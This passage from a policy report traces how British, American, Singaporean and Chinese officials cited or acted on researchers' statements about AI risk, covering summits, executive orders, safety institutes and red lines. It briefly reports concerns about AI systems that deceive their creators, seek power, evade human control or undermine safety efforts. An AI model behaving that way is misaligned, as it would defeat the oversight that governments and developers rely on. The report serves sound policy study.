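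On the scale used here, the British government certainly cited the extinction statement. It plausibly also acted on the statement in calling the summit and in the taskforce's turn towards safety, but neither link is proven. Officials' notes and drafts from the two weeks between the Downing Street meeting and the announcement of the summit might show whether it did.

### What outlasted Sunak

Sunak lost the general election in the summer of 2024. Labour had promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", which went further than anything Sunak had offered. In January 2025 TIME reported that the promised rules had not yet appeared in Parliament.

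The institute survived the change of government. By then it had tested 16 models, including at least three frontier models not yet released to the public. It could find dangers but could not certify that a model was safe, and it often did not publish its results. Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Opinio Juris, 2025) describes "a sharp turn" in British policy that year. But the institute's standing with the companies grew. Cavanaugh and Singer write in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (2026) that it was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026.

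Clifford went on to work on Labour's plan for AI and economic growth, and de Zoete, who left Downing Street in July 2024, was a director of the institute by November 2026. The scientific report became a regular publication. The summits continued, though less often than the British had hoped. In October 2023 they wanted follow-up meetings every six months, but the summit in India came a year after the Paris summit of February 2025.

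Sunak's reluctance to regulate has been just as durable. Andy Burnham, another Labour politician, became prime minister in July 2026. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that by October his ministers were still struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked whether a body that depended on the companies' goodwill was still adequate as calls for regulation grew.

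On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) mentioned "extraordinary predictions from both companies and employees" and said the government took such warnings extremely seriously. The reference to employees suggests *Pacing the Frontier*, but it is too vague to count even as an echo.

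The measures that accompanied his speech were about defence. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would consider using a cyber security bill to cover loss of control and the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. Ministers also promised support for AI verification, which means checking companies' claims about how they built and tested their systems. Such checks could also serve the pacing the employees had in mind, but ministers left the details for later. The measures did not include the law on frontier AI companies that Labour had promised in 2024.

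Britain's larger promises are now international. At the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, the foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, pledged to make control of AI central to the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. He wanted a single set of global standards. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes him as saying of the technology leaders, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." He was answering Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who had spoken at the meeting. Both had signed the extinction statement in 2023, but Miliband was responding to their testimony. Company heads had also warned a British minister in person in May 2023, and in neither case was a signed statement necessary.

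Burnham repeated the G20 pledge in more detail to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. *Burnham* (Self, 2026) lists four "guardrails" he wanted countries to agree on, covering human control, transparency, independent checks and misuse. Independent experts would check how developers manage risks, and developers would report incidents quickly. Both ideas were in the September statement on recursive self-improvement, which Burnham named as the approaching danger. The statement's signatories also wanted governments to limit such work under a common threshold, but Burnham proposed neither a limit nor a threshold.

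Sunak had read out a sentence by outside researchers and executives, whereas Burnham read from a letter by his own AI Security Institute. Its directors, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also warned that there might be no clear evidence of a sharp acceleration until it was under way.

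Burnham also told MPs that AI tools had enabled a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before, and that November had seen more AI-assisted attacks than the previous six months combined. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he hoped for a G20 accord during the British presidency but accepted that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027.

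## The United States: partial adoption, reversal and refusal

American officials acknowledged the extinction statement only when journalists asked, as they had with the pause letter two months earlier, whereas Sunak responded at once and without prompting. President Biden later ordered several measures of the kind researchers had requested, but President Trump revoked that order when he returned to office in January 2025. In 2026 Trump's officials brought back a voluntary form of testing but told the United Nations they wanted no new international structure to constrain AI.

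### Answers from the podium

On 30 March 2023 a reporter told the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, that a thousand of the world's smartest people wanted the government to regulate AI, and asked whether it would. She had nothing to announce, according to the American Presidency Project's transcript. She said the administration had already addressed many of the pause letter's concerns in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles for developers from October 2022, and she referred five times to a "comprehensive process". Nobody mentioned the six-month halt that the signatories wanted. She said the letter had come out "yesterday", which supports 29 March as its date.

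The reporter then quoted a different warning, from an expert at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who wanted an indefinite pause and said that otherwise "literally everyone on Earth will die". The Center for AI Safety was probably referring to this exchange when it recalled Jean-Pierre laughing at extinction risk. She laughed along with the room, but her first remark was about the reporter's delivery, and she then said that the administration was taking the subject very seriously. She seems to have had no prepared answer, which is weak evidence of what the administration thought.

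The following Tuesday, Biden told his science advisers that the country had to address AI's possible risks to society, the economy and national security, according to VentureBeat's *Biden says U.S. must address potential risks of AI*. The article notes that the letter had appeared nearly a week before, but his remark is too general to show that he was drawing on it.

The White House responded to the extinction statement in much the same way. On the day it came out, a reporter asked Jean-Pierre whether Biden agreed with it. She replied that the country had to mitigate AI's risks before it could seize the opportunities, but did not say whether he agreed (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2023). She also described the statement as a letter from "Elon Musk and CEOs", possibly confusing it with the pause letter, which Musk had signed.

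The next day another reporter asked John Kirby, spokesman for the National Security Council, whether the council took the warning seriously. "So, yes, we're taking this extremely seriously," he said, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023). But he had first said that the administration had taken AI's promise and challenges seriously since coming into office, and he cited a recent White House meeting with the heads of technology companies, so the warning may not have changed the administration's position.

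Both texts barely count as cited, because officials acknowledged them in response to questions, whereas Sunak and von der Leyen read out the extinction statement in prepared speeches. Neither Jean-Pierre nor Kirby accepted or refused the signatories' requests.

### From Senate testimony to Executive Order 14110

The Senate was more receptive to signers. On 16 May 2023 a subcommittee of the Judiciary Committee questioned Sam Altman, who signed the extinction statement two weeks later, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter. On 25 July it heard Bengio, Russell and Dario Amodei, who had all signed the extinction statement.

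In May, Altman proposed a new agency to license the most capable models. The subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, included a licensing regime in a framework for legislation that September, but Congress did not enact it. A licensing body would have met the pause letter's call for new regulators, but the senators had heard the proposal directly from a company head and could have adopted the idea without the letter.

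On 21 July the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, to protect the models' weights and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. Outside checks and watermarks were both on the pause letter's list, but Kirby's answer suggests that the commitments came more directly from the partnership between government and industry that Biden wanted. Kirby had described the May meeting with company heads as part of that partnership.

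Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, making some of this compulsory. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it. Companies training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the government about the training, their security measures and the results of safety tests. Anyone acquiring a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. The Commerce Department was to write guidance on watermarks. The order's definition of the models it covered mentioned systems that could evade human control through deception, a risk similar to the one the signatories feared.

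The requirement to report computing clusters is the American measure most likely to have come from a researchers' statement. The pause letter had made an unusual demand for tracking of "large pools of computational capability", and Biden's order followed seven months later, adding a computing threshold that the letter had left open. But specialists in AI policy had discussed oversight of computing power before the letter, and officials could have taken the idea from them. Without drafts of the order or a drafter's account, the evidence shows only that the order resembles the letter's secondary demands. The order did not include the main demand, a pause, and its threshold was probably too high to cover any model then on sale.

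The connection with the extinction statement, which had asked for no specific measure, is looser still.

The United States also took a step resembling what the British had negotiated at Bletchley. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, describes agreements that gave NIST, the federal standards agency, access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The agreements did not require anyone to publish test results, and they left out other frontier companies.

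### Revocation and the race with China

Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The Congressional Research Service identifies the revoking order as "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions". The revocation came nine days before the first full *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment that the United States had agreed to support in 2023.

The revocation rejected Biden's policy, but it refused the researchers' requests only if the policy came from them, which is unproven. It does show that policy made by executive order is easily undone. Third Way (2026), a centre-left think tank, complained that since 2023 the guardrails for frontier models had "been built up and torn down multiple times" by executive action, leaving developers unable to plan.

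In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. CEI, a think tank that favours free markets, describes it as a plan for keeping America's competitive advantage over China. Its three parts cover faster innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. CEI's technology director, Jessica Melugin, called it a mixed bag but approved of its resistance to regulation by the states. The plan supported evaluating models, which fit some of what researchers wanted, but officials presented AI mainly as a race to win.

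The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* appeared two months later, during the UN General Assembly. That same week Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The organisers wanted an enforceable international agreement, so his statement in effect refused their central request, although he did not name them. The United States might still have been open to discussing a looser agreement between states, without a central body.

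The government's response to the superintelligence statement of October 2025 is harder to classify. On 11 December, seven weeks after the statement's launch, Trump signed another order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). Its opening section states that American leadership in AI will promote national and economic security and "dominance across many domains". A government with that aim is unlikely to prohibit the most powerful form of the technology. But an unfriendly policy is not a public rejection, and concluding that the government ignored the statement would require a proper search of the record. The same is true of the *Science* paper of May 2024, which called for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety.

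### Executive Order 14409

By the spring of 2026 the administration, which had rolled back Biden's rules, had partly changed course. Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight* (2026) records that in May the administration announced that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed American AI safety institute, would test frontier models before their public release. Data & Society, a research group on the social effects of technology, thought oversight was long overdue but objected to relying on a single check in a laboratory. It wanted checks at every stage of development and use, and for more than just "frontier" models.

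Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Under the order, agencies develop a classified test of what AI models can do in cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The public release may come later still.

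All of this is voluntary for the companies, and the order states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, industry representatives had argued that a longer review period would slow product releases.

| Request in the pause letter | Order 14110, October 2023 | Order 14409, June 2026 |
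|---|---|---|
| Pause training above GPT-4 | No | No |
| Track powerful systems | Compulsory reports above 10²⁶ operations | The NSA identifies models with advanced cyber capabilities; companies choose whether to take part |
| Track large pools of computing power | Compulsory reports on large clusters | No |
| Watermarks | Guidance from the Commerce Department | No |
| Outside checks | Companies share their own test results | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days |
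| New regulator | No | No, and an explicit disclaimer of licensing |

The later order goes further than Biden's reporting rules in one respect, because officials can examine a model themselves instead of receiving the company's own results. But the danger they are looking for has changed. The Congressional Research Service describes a shift from AI safety, such as making systems act in line with human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattacks. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* were worried about automated AI research, but a model that was very good at it and only modestly good at hacking might never qualify as a covered model. The researchers also warn that developers could decline to take part, and that 30 days could be too short to find the problems.

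In practice the government was less permissive than the order suggests. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, as Nolan reported. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide access into restricted tiers after officials found that it had similar capabilities. So the administration could use its existing powers to hold up a model without a licensing system. Officials decided case by case, with few published rules. No researchers' statement had asked for this kind of control, and it would do little to reassure those who wanted independent auditors.

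Order 14409 came eight weeks before *Pacing the Frontier*, so it cannot be a response to it. The order may instead have influenced *Pacing the Frontier*, since it fits the existing monitoring work that the employees said they were building on.

### After *Pacing the Frontier*

The employees addressed the US government alone. Their employers OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and the day after its launch Altman said that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The White House could therefore hardly say that the leading American companies opposed the idea. Yet industry had resisted a longer review only that spring. A company may reasonably object to a delay to its own next product while supporting a future delay that applies to every competitor.

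Articles such as ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) and Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026) reported the request for tools as a call for a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signers he had spoken to did not want a pause. An official who relied on the headlines could have rejected a slowdown without responding to the actual request for tools.

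There is no sign of a direct White House reply, and Nolan reported none the day after the launch. This is not enough evidence to grade the statement as ignored, particularly because two of the companies backing the employees were in regular contact with officials about their models.

*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a House bill that proposes audits of frontier developers and transparency reports. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, five days before the employees' statement, so the statement could not have prompted it. They had drawn the bill from a larger draft, the Great American AI Act, which the Congressional Research Service was already discussing on 9 July. The 19 House members who asked for hearings in August wrote after the statement but did not mention it.

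A letter dated 4 September on a New York State Assembly page (2026) came closer to the employees' language. It called on all frontier laboratories to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify. It presented this as a supplement to government action, which it said was likely to move more slowly than the technology. The word "pacing" and the demand for common restraint plausibly echo the employees, but the letter comes from state politics and asks the companies to do what the employees said they could not do alone. In that respect it resembles the pause letter more than the July statement.

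Meanwhile the companies' own warnings became more pointed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him and reports that OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development after the break-in at Hugging Face. So at least one company could slow some of its work without waiting for the federal government, though a partial pause at a single laboratory would not solve the problem of competition.

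### Kratsios at the Security Council

Kratsios gave the clearest official answer on 23 September 2026, when Altman and Amodei appealed to the UN Security Council for safeguards. He told the council that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" and did not justify a new global governance structure. He wanted allies and partners to share in the technology's benefits, according to AsiaOne.

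Kratsios's answer was a refusal of any proposal to create a new international institution, but only a partial refusal of *Pacing the Frontier*. The first half of his answer did not address the employees' request, because they had not asked for a pause. The second half was more relevant, because an international effort to develop "governance tools" might well lead to a new structure. But he did not reject joint research on how to verify what a laboratory is doing, which would not need a new structure. His speech also ruled out much of what AI Safety Connect and its partners wanted in their statement on recursive self-improvement, but it cannot have been a reply to that statement, which was published a day later.

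Xi Jinping was then on his way to Washington for a state visit, and the AI industry was waiting to see what he and Trump would agree. An agreement between the two countries to verify limits on automated research would have come closer to the employees' request than anything a UN body could offer without the two countries. It is unclear what the visit produced on AI, so it cannot count as uptake. Trump's later remarks suggest that it did not settle the rivalry. Reuters reported that in early November he said he did not mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. He would have had less reason to add that condition if the two governments had already agreed to common limits.

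### The administration's case and the signers' case

Trump's officials have given several reasons for their position, and some of them are strong. One is competition with China. The United States could end up with weaker defences and less say over how anyone uses the technology if it heeds the warnings and slows down while China does not. Another reason is growth. In Order 14409, Trump credits lighter regulation with enormous investment, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) names continued leadership in AI innovation as an aim of the order.

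Security is another argument for speed. The order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI tools to defend their networks. Attackers who target these institutions will not observe a pause, and delaying a capable model also delays its use in defence. The administration still gives some weight to control. A memorandum that Trump signed three days after the order tells national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, but also requires the systems they adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service.

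*Pacing the Frontier* starts from the same competition but concludes that somebody has to build the means for everyone to slow down together. Nolan writes that some experts compare this to nuclear arms control, in which each side accepts limits because it can check that the other is keeping them. The researcher David Krueger told her that it would be "insane" to hand AI development over to AI systems that were not clearly aligned. If he is right, winning the race gives a country little protection, because it may not control what it has built.

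The two sides therefore differ mainly on whether a rival's promises can be verified and on how likely a loss of control is if the race continues. The signers concede that the tools for verification do not yet exist, so the argument from competition is much stronger against a pause than against their actual request, which is to fund research on such tools. That research would not slow any American model, and the United States would lose little if it failed.

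Officials have not publicly explained why even researching whether an agreement is possible would be a mistake. The administration could object that having the tools would create pressure to use them, that inspectors who can check a laboratory's training runs might also learn its secrets, and that a democracy with a free press might keep to an agreement more faithfully than its rival. These are good reasons to design an agreement carefully, but weaker reasons for not finding out whether one is possible.

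### The Clayton task force

In mid-September, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). This was the plainest presidential rejection of the extinction statement's premise. But on 4 October he announced a task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reported that the task force would have 120 days to analyse AI's risks and opportunities, and placed the announcement in the context of growing global calls for safety measures. By then those calls included the employees' statement, the national leaders' Call for Control and the company heads' testimony at the UN. That summer's break-ins had given the president another reason to act. Nothing connects the task force specifically to *Pacing the Frontier*.

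Its assignment also differs from the employees' request, because Trump ordered a domestic review and they had asked for an international effort. Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that he sees AI largely as a national security matter, which is also the approach in Order 14409. That could help with verification, since intelligence agencies have long experience of monitoring rival states. It could also lead the reviewers to concentrate on China and give less attention to American laboratories.

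On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). In early December the task force was still about two months from its deadline, which falls around 1 February 2027 if the 120 days run from the announcement. A recommendation to fund pacing or verification tools with other countries would be the first American measure that fits the July request. The task force's papers might show whether its members used the statement.

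## Singapore and China: governments that host researchers' statements

Singapore's government organised the meetings at which researchers agreed on the Singapore Consensus, whereas no government helped to write the extinction statement or *Pacing the Frontier*. In China, research institutes co-hosted two of the dialogues at which Chinese and Western scientists signed joint statements, and senior officials met the scientists during the same visits. Both governments were clearly aware of the researchers' work, but it is harder to tell whether the researchers changed either government's views or the governments gave a platform to people they already agreed with.

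### The first Singapore Consensus

The first Singapore meeting, in April 2025, produced a list of research problems instead of a warning. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article by Singaporean officials on a website of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, counts more than 100 experts from 11 countries, including researchers, policymakers and company staff. They sorted the problems into three areas:

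- Assessing risk: measuring how likely and how severe a harm is, precisely enough for others to repeat the measurement, and making it possible for outsiders to audit developers.
- Building trustworthy systems: specifying what a system should do, designing it accordingly and verifying that the result meets the specification.
- Monitoring and intervening after deployment: watching systems in use and stepping in when they go wrong.

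According to the Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the 2025 edition built on the *International AI Safety Report*, whose first full edition had come out three months earlier. Casper and Mindermann, who led the writing of the 2026 edition with Oskar Galeev of the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, describe how the writers collected research proposals from the report and other research agendas. The writers then sent a draft to the steering committee and all the participants, and revised it over several rounds of written and in-person comments.

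The organisers wanted to keep the points on which a diverse group broadly agreed. Such a process tends to remove proposals that a sizeable minority dislikes, and the organisers had already excluded research on AI policy. Contributors could therefore agree on the text without deciding what governments should forbid.

### The 2026 edition

Singapore held the second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026 and published the result in July. Contributors from 13 countries added a fourth research area, societal resilience, because growing numbers of incidents had convinced them that preventing harm was not enough. This research would help society cope when safeguards fail, for example by patching software faster or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

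A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. One is least privilege, which in computer security means giving a program only the access it needs. Others include traceable identity, interruptibility and human oversight. The report draws on what leading developers already do, so it is closer to a guide to good practice than a research agenda.

The Consensus also comes with a note that sorts the research by policy area, from cyberattacks and child safety to loss of control. The note is introduced with a reminder that the Consensus is "not a policy document". Although the Consensus does not propose a law, its executive summary makes a policy argument when it says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and ways to hold developers accountable.

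Some of the research priorities also resemble what the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* requested that month. The note for policymakers lists ways to measure how far AI has automated AI research, and secure systems for alerting outside authorities when a company's internal use of AI crosses a regulatory threshold. It also lists hardware that would let companies or even states prove they are keeping their commitments without revealing proprietary information. A government could fund all of this work, including some of the tools the employees said the world lacked, without supporting a slowdown.

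### How other governments used the Consensus

On 28 May 2025, a month after the first meeting, ministers and senior officials from 18 countries and international organisations discussed AI safety at a closed-door roundtable in Singapore. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, chaired it and released a summary. *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore Government-to-Government Roundtable on Digital Trust* (Singapore Ministry of Digital Development and Information, 2025) records that the Singapore Consensus "was acknowledged as an important document" for future global conversations. Participants stressed the need for joint research by industry and academia, supported by government funding.

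This counts as a citation by Singapore. It is weaker evidence about the other governments, because the chair wrote the summary and did not list who attended or what each of them said. Guests at a minister's meeting are also unlikely to object when the host praises its own conference. A separate endorsement from one of those governments would be stronger evidence.

Officials at the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the Singaporean agency that helped to run the meeting, wrote the article on the OECD's website. A disclaimer separates their opinions from the OECD's, so the article does not show international recognition either. The officials suggest that the ten countries of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) could use the Consensus as a common language for research and regulation. Singapore is well placed to promote that idea because it chairs ASEAN's working group on AI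 governance. The officials describe ASEAN guides to AI governance and a regional exercise in testing models as earlier work by Singapore, not as results of the Consensus.

There is no known grant, joint test by safety institutes or measure by another government that anyone attributes to the Consensus. Neither the roundtable summary nor the officials' article mentions one. In July 2026 Casper and Mindermann wrote that they still hoped the Consensus could inform research funding. They also observed that investment in AI capabilities continued to outpace work on safety. But nobody appears to have searched grant announcements or the safety institutes' research plans, where such a link would most likely appear, so it is too early to conclude that other governments ignored the Consensus.

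The list of contributors is better evidence of interest abroad. In 2026 it included staff from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes, the EU's AI Office and India's electronics and IT ministry. They took part as individuals, but government agencies don't usually send staff abroad for a two-day meeting unless they are interested in it. The participants could have changed their institutes' research afterwards without any public record. The list includes no US government body, although staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft took part.

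### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The other main series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, began in Britain in October 2023. Bengio and Russell convened the first meeting with the Chinese scientists Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, has since run four more.

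| Dialogue | Partners | Main requests | Contact with governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI, Ditchley Foundation | Register powerful models, audit developers, shut down systems that cross red lines | Published the day before the Bletchley summit |
| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Prohibit five kinds of dangerous system | Met senior Chinese officials |
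| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | Emergency agreements between states, safety guarantees, research on verification | Presented to policymakers |
| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Compulsory safety evaluations, red lines that an international body helps to verify | Met senior Chinese officials |
| London, 17–19 April 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Legally binding thresholds for testing and delaying models, screening of DNA orders | None reported |

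The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Russell founded, published the full text of the first meeting's Oxford statement in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The signatories wanted governments to make developers register any model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to satisfy regulators, during training as well as before release, that their systems would not cross red lines. The signatories also called on companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, the same share that appeared in a *Science* paper the following May. Yao and Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, both co-wrote that paper.

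At the Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), the scientists agreed on a set of red lines. They wanted to prohibit systems that can seek power, deceive their creators, help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, as well as systems that can copy or improve themselves without "explicit human approval and assistance". They agreed on this eighteen months before the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* and two and a half years before the statement on recursive self-improvement.

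The phrase about approval leaves a large gap, because a company could let AI systems do nearly all of its research and stay within the limit as long as somebody signed off each new model. *Pacing the Frontier* raises the concern that people could end up approving work they no longer understand. A requirement for human approval does not address that concern, though it may have looked like a strong safeguard in 2024.

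On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), a press release from FAR.AI, which then housed the Safe AI Forum. The press release does not name the officials or specify which red lines they liked. Only the organisers have described the conversation, and officials are normally polite to eminent foreign visitors, so the enthusiasm may have been courtesy.

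Six months later, the scientists met in Venice. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes their proposal for emergency agreements, under which national safety authorities would work together and commit to registering models. Ong Chen Hui, who signed in Venice, was an assistant chief executive of the agency that later helped to run the Singapore meetings. Eight of the 14 members of the steering committee for the 2026 Singapore Consensus had signed at least one statement from the dialogues. The two series are therefore not independent evidence of what researchers think.

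The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) reports that Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai, met Hinton and other experts on 24 July, during the Shanghai dialogue. (WAIC is the World AI Conference, which the city hosts every summer.) Chen told them that AI was a strategic priority for Shanghai's development and encouraged them to collaborate more closely through the conference. It is unclear whether they discussed the statement.

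The statement's signatories wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Two of them, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, work for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-backed research body, according to the list in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

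The scientists' focus changed again in London, where they warned mainly about people misusing AI and predicted that individuals and groups with very few resources would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year. The statement appears in Chinese and English in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), published by AIR, the institute for AI industry research that Zhang founded at Tsinghua. It mentions loss of control near the end, as one of the risks ahead. The signatories say that the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate, and that governments and developers should set the thresholds for testing and delaying models through "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".

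Six weeks later, US President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which includes part of this idea: it singles out models with advanced cyber capabilities and provides for government access before release. The order is entirely voluntary, and nothing connects it to the London statement. Both were more likely responses to Anthropic's Mythos models, whose hacking abilities had alarmed scientists and officials that spring.

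### From signatories to a Chinese safety institute

The best evidence that the scientists influenced Chinese policy concerns the China AI Safety and Development Association, which a group of Chinese experts launched in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI summit. They described it as China's version of an AI safety institute. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) traced its origins in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents.

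They identify four people as central to building the association. Three are at Tsinghua: Yao, Xue and Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs. The fourth, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had signed the extinction statement in May 2023. All four signed the Beijing and Venice statements. They also have access to the government that most foreign signatories lack. Xue advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and Zeng sits on a national committee for AI governance.

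Singer and colleagues describe the route from the scientists to the new institution in roughly these steps:

1. In the late 2010s a small group of Chinese scientists began to worry about catastrophic risks from AI.
2. In 2023 Chinese experts signed the extinction statement and the Oxford statement, and Chinese officials attended the Bletchley summit. This made the subject more respectable in China.
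3. Britain and the United States announced safety institutes, and the Chinese experts wanted a counterpart that could talk to them.
4. In June 2024 several Chinese panellists at a Beijing conference welcomed the idea of an institute, in reply to comments by Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute.
5. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leaders included "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system" among their goals for the next five years.
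6. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed for the role, and the association that emerged in Paris combined existing institutions instead of choosing one winner.

On this account, the extinction statement helped, but the foreign institutes were the immediate stimulus. The Chinese government's interest in controlling AI also predates the statements. In 2021 an advisory body that Xue chaired published ethical norms for the science ministry, including a call to keep AI under human control at all times. The party's goal of July 2024 is less clear than it sounds in English, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. The official explanation of the goal mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, but not extinction.

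The association fits what the scientists had asked for. The Oxford signatories wanted "a global network of dedicated AI safety research and governance institutions", and the Venice signatories urged states to encourage safety institutes, according to IDAIS (2024). At the launch in Paris, the organisers circulated a document calling for scientific agreement on red lines and for early warning thresholds for systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The document closely repeats the dialogues' demands, which is unsurprising because an institute led by Yao co-hosted the launch.

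This makes the association hard to grade. The signatories had requested such a measure, and detailed evidence shows how it came about, but they largely built it themselves with a government's support. It shows that well-connected scientists can create an institution in China, but gives much less evidence about whether the leadership accepted their argument. Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association mainly because it wanted a part in international discussions.

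The association's resources and public presentation support that reading. In mid-2025 it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, whereas the British institute began with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. It did not test models, and its website existed only in English. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

A second measure affects developers more directly. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance that works under the guidance of the industry ministry. Wei Kai of CAICT chairs the alliance's general working group. The commitments resemble those companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and Singer and colleagues treat them as a domestic version of that foreign idea. A government-backed body thus copied an agreement between governments and companies,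 and scientists had only a background role.

### What Chinese leaders have said

Chinese officials sometimes talk about AI risk much as the scientists do. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects examples. One speaker wanted to ensure that mankind could "press the stop button at critical moments", which is close to the Oxford demand for rapid shutdown. In March 2025 China's ambassador in Washington compared AI to Pandora's box. The next month the party's top leadership body, the Politburo, held a study session on AI and called for "systems for technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". The Venice signatories had proposed emergency preparedness seven months earlier, but they wanted agreements between countries, while the Politburo described systems that China could build alone.

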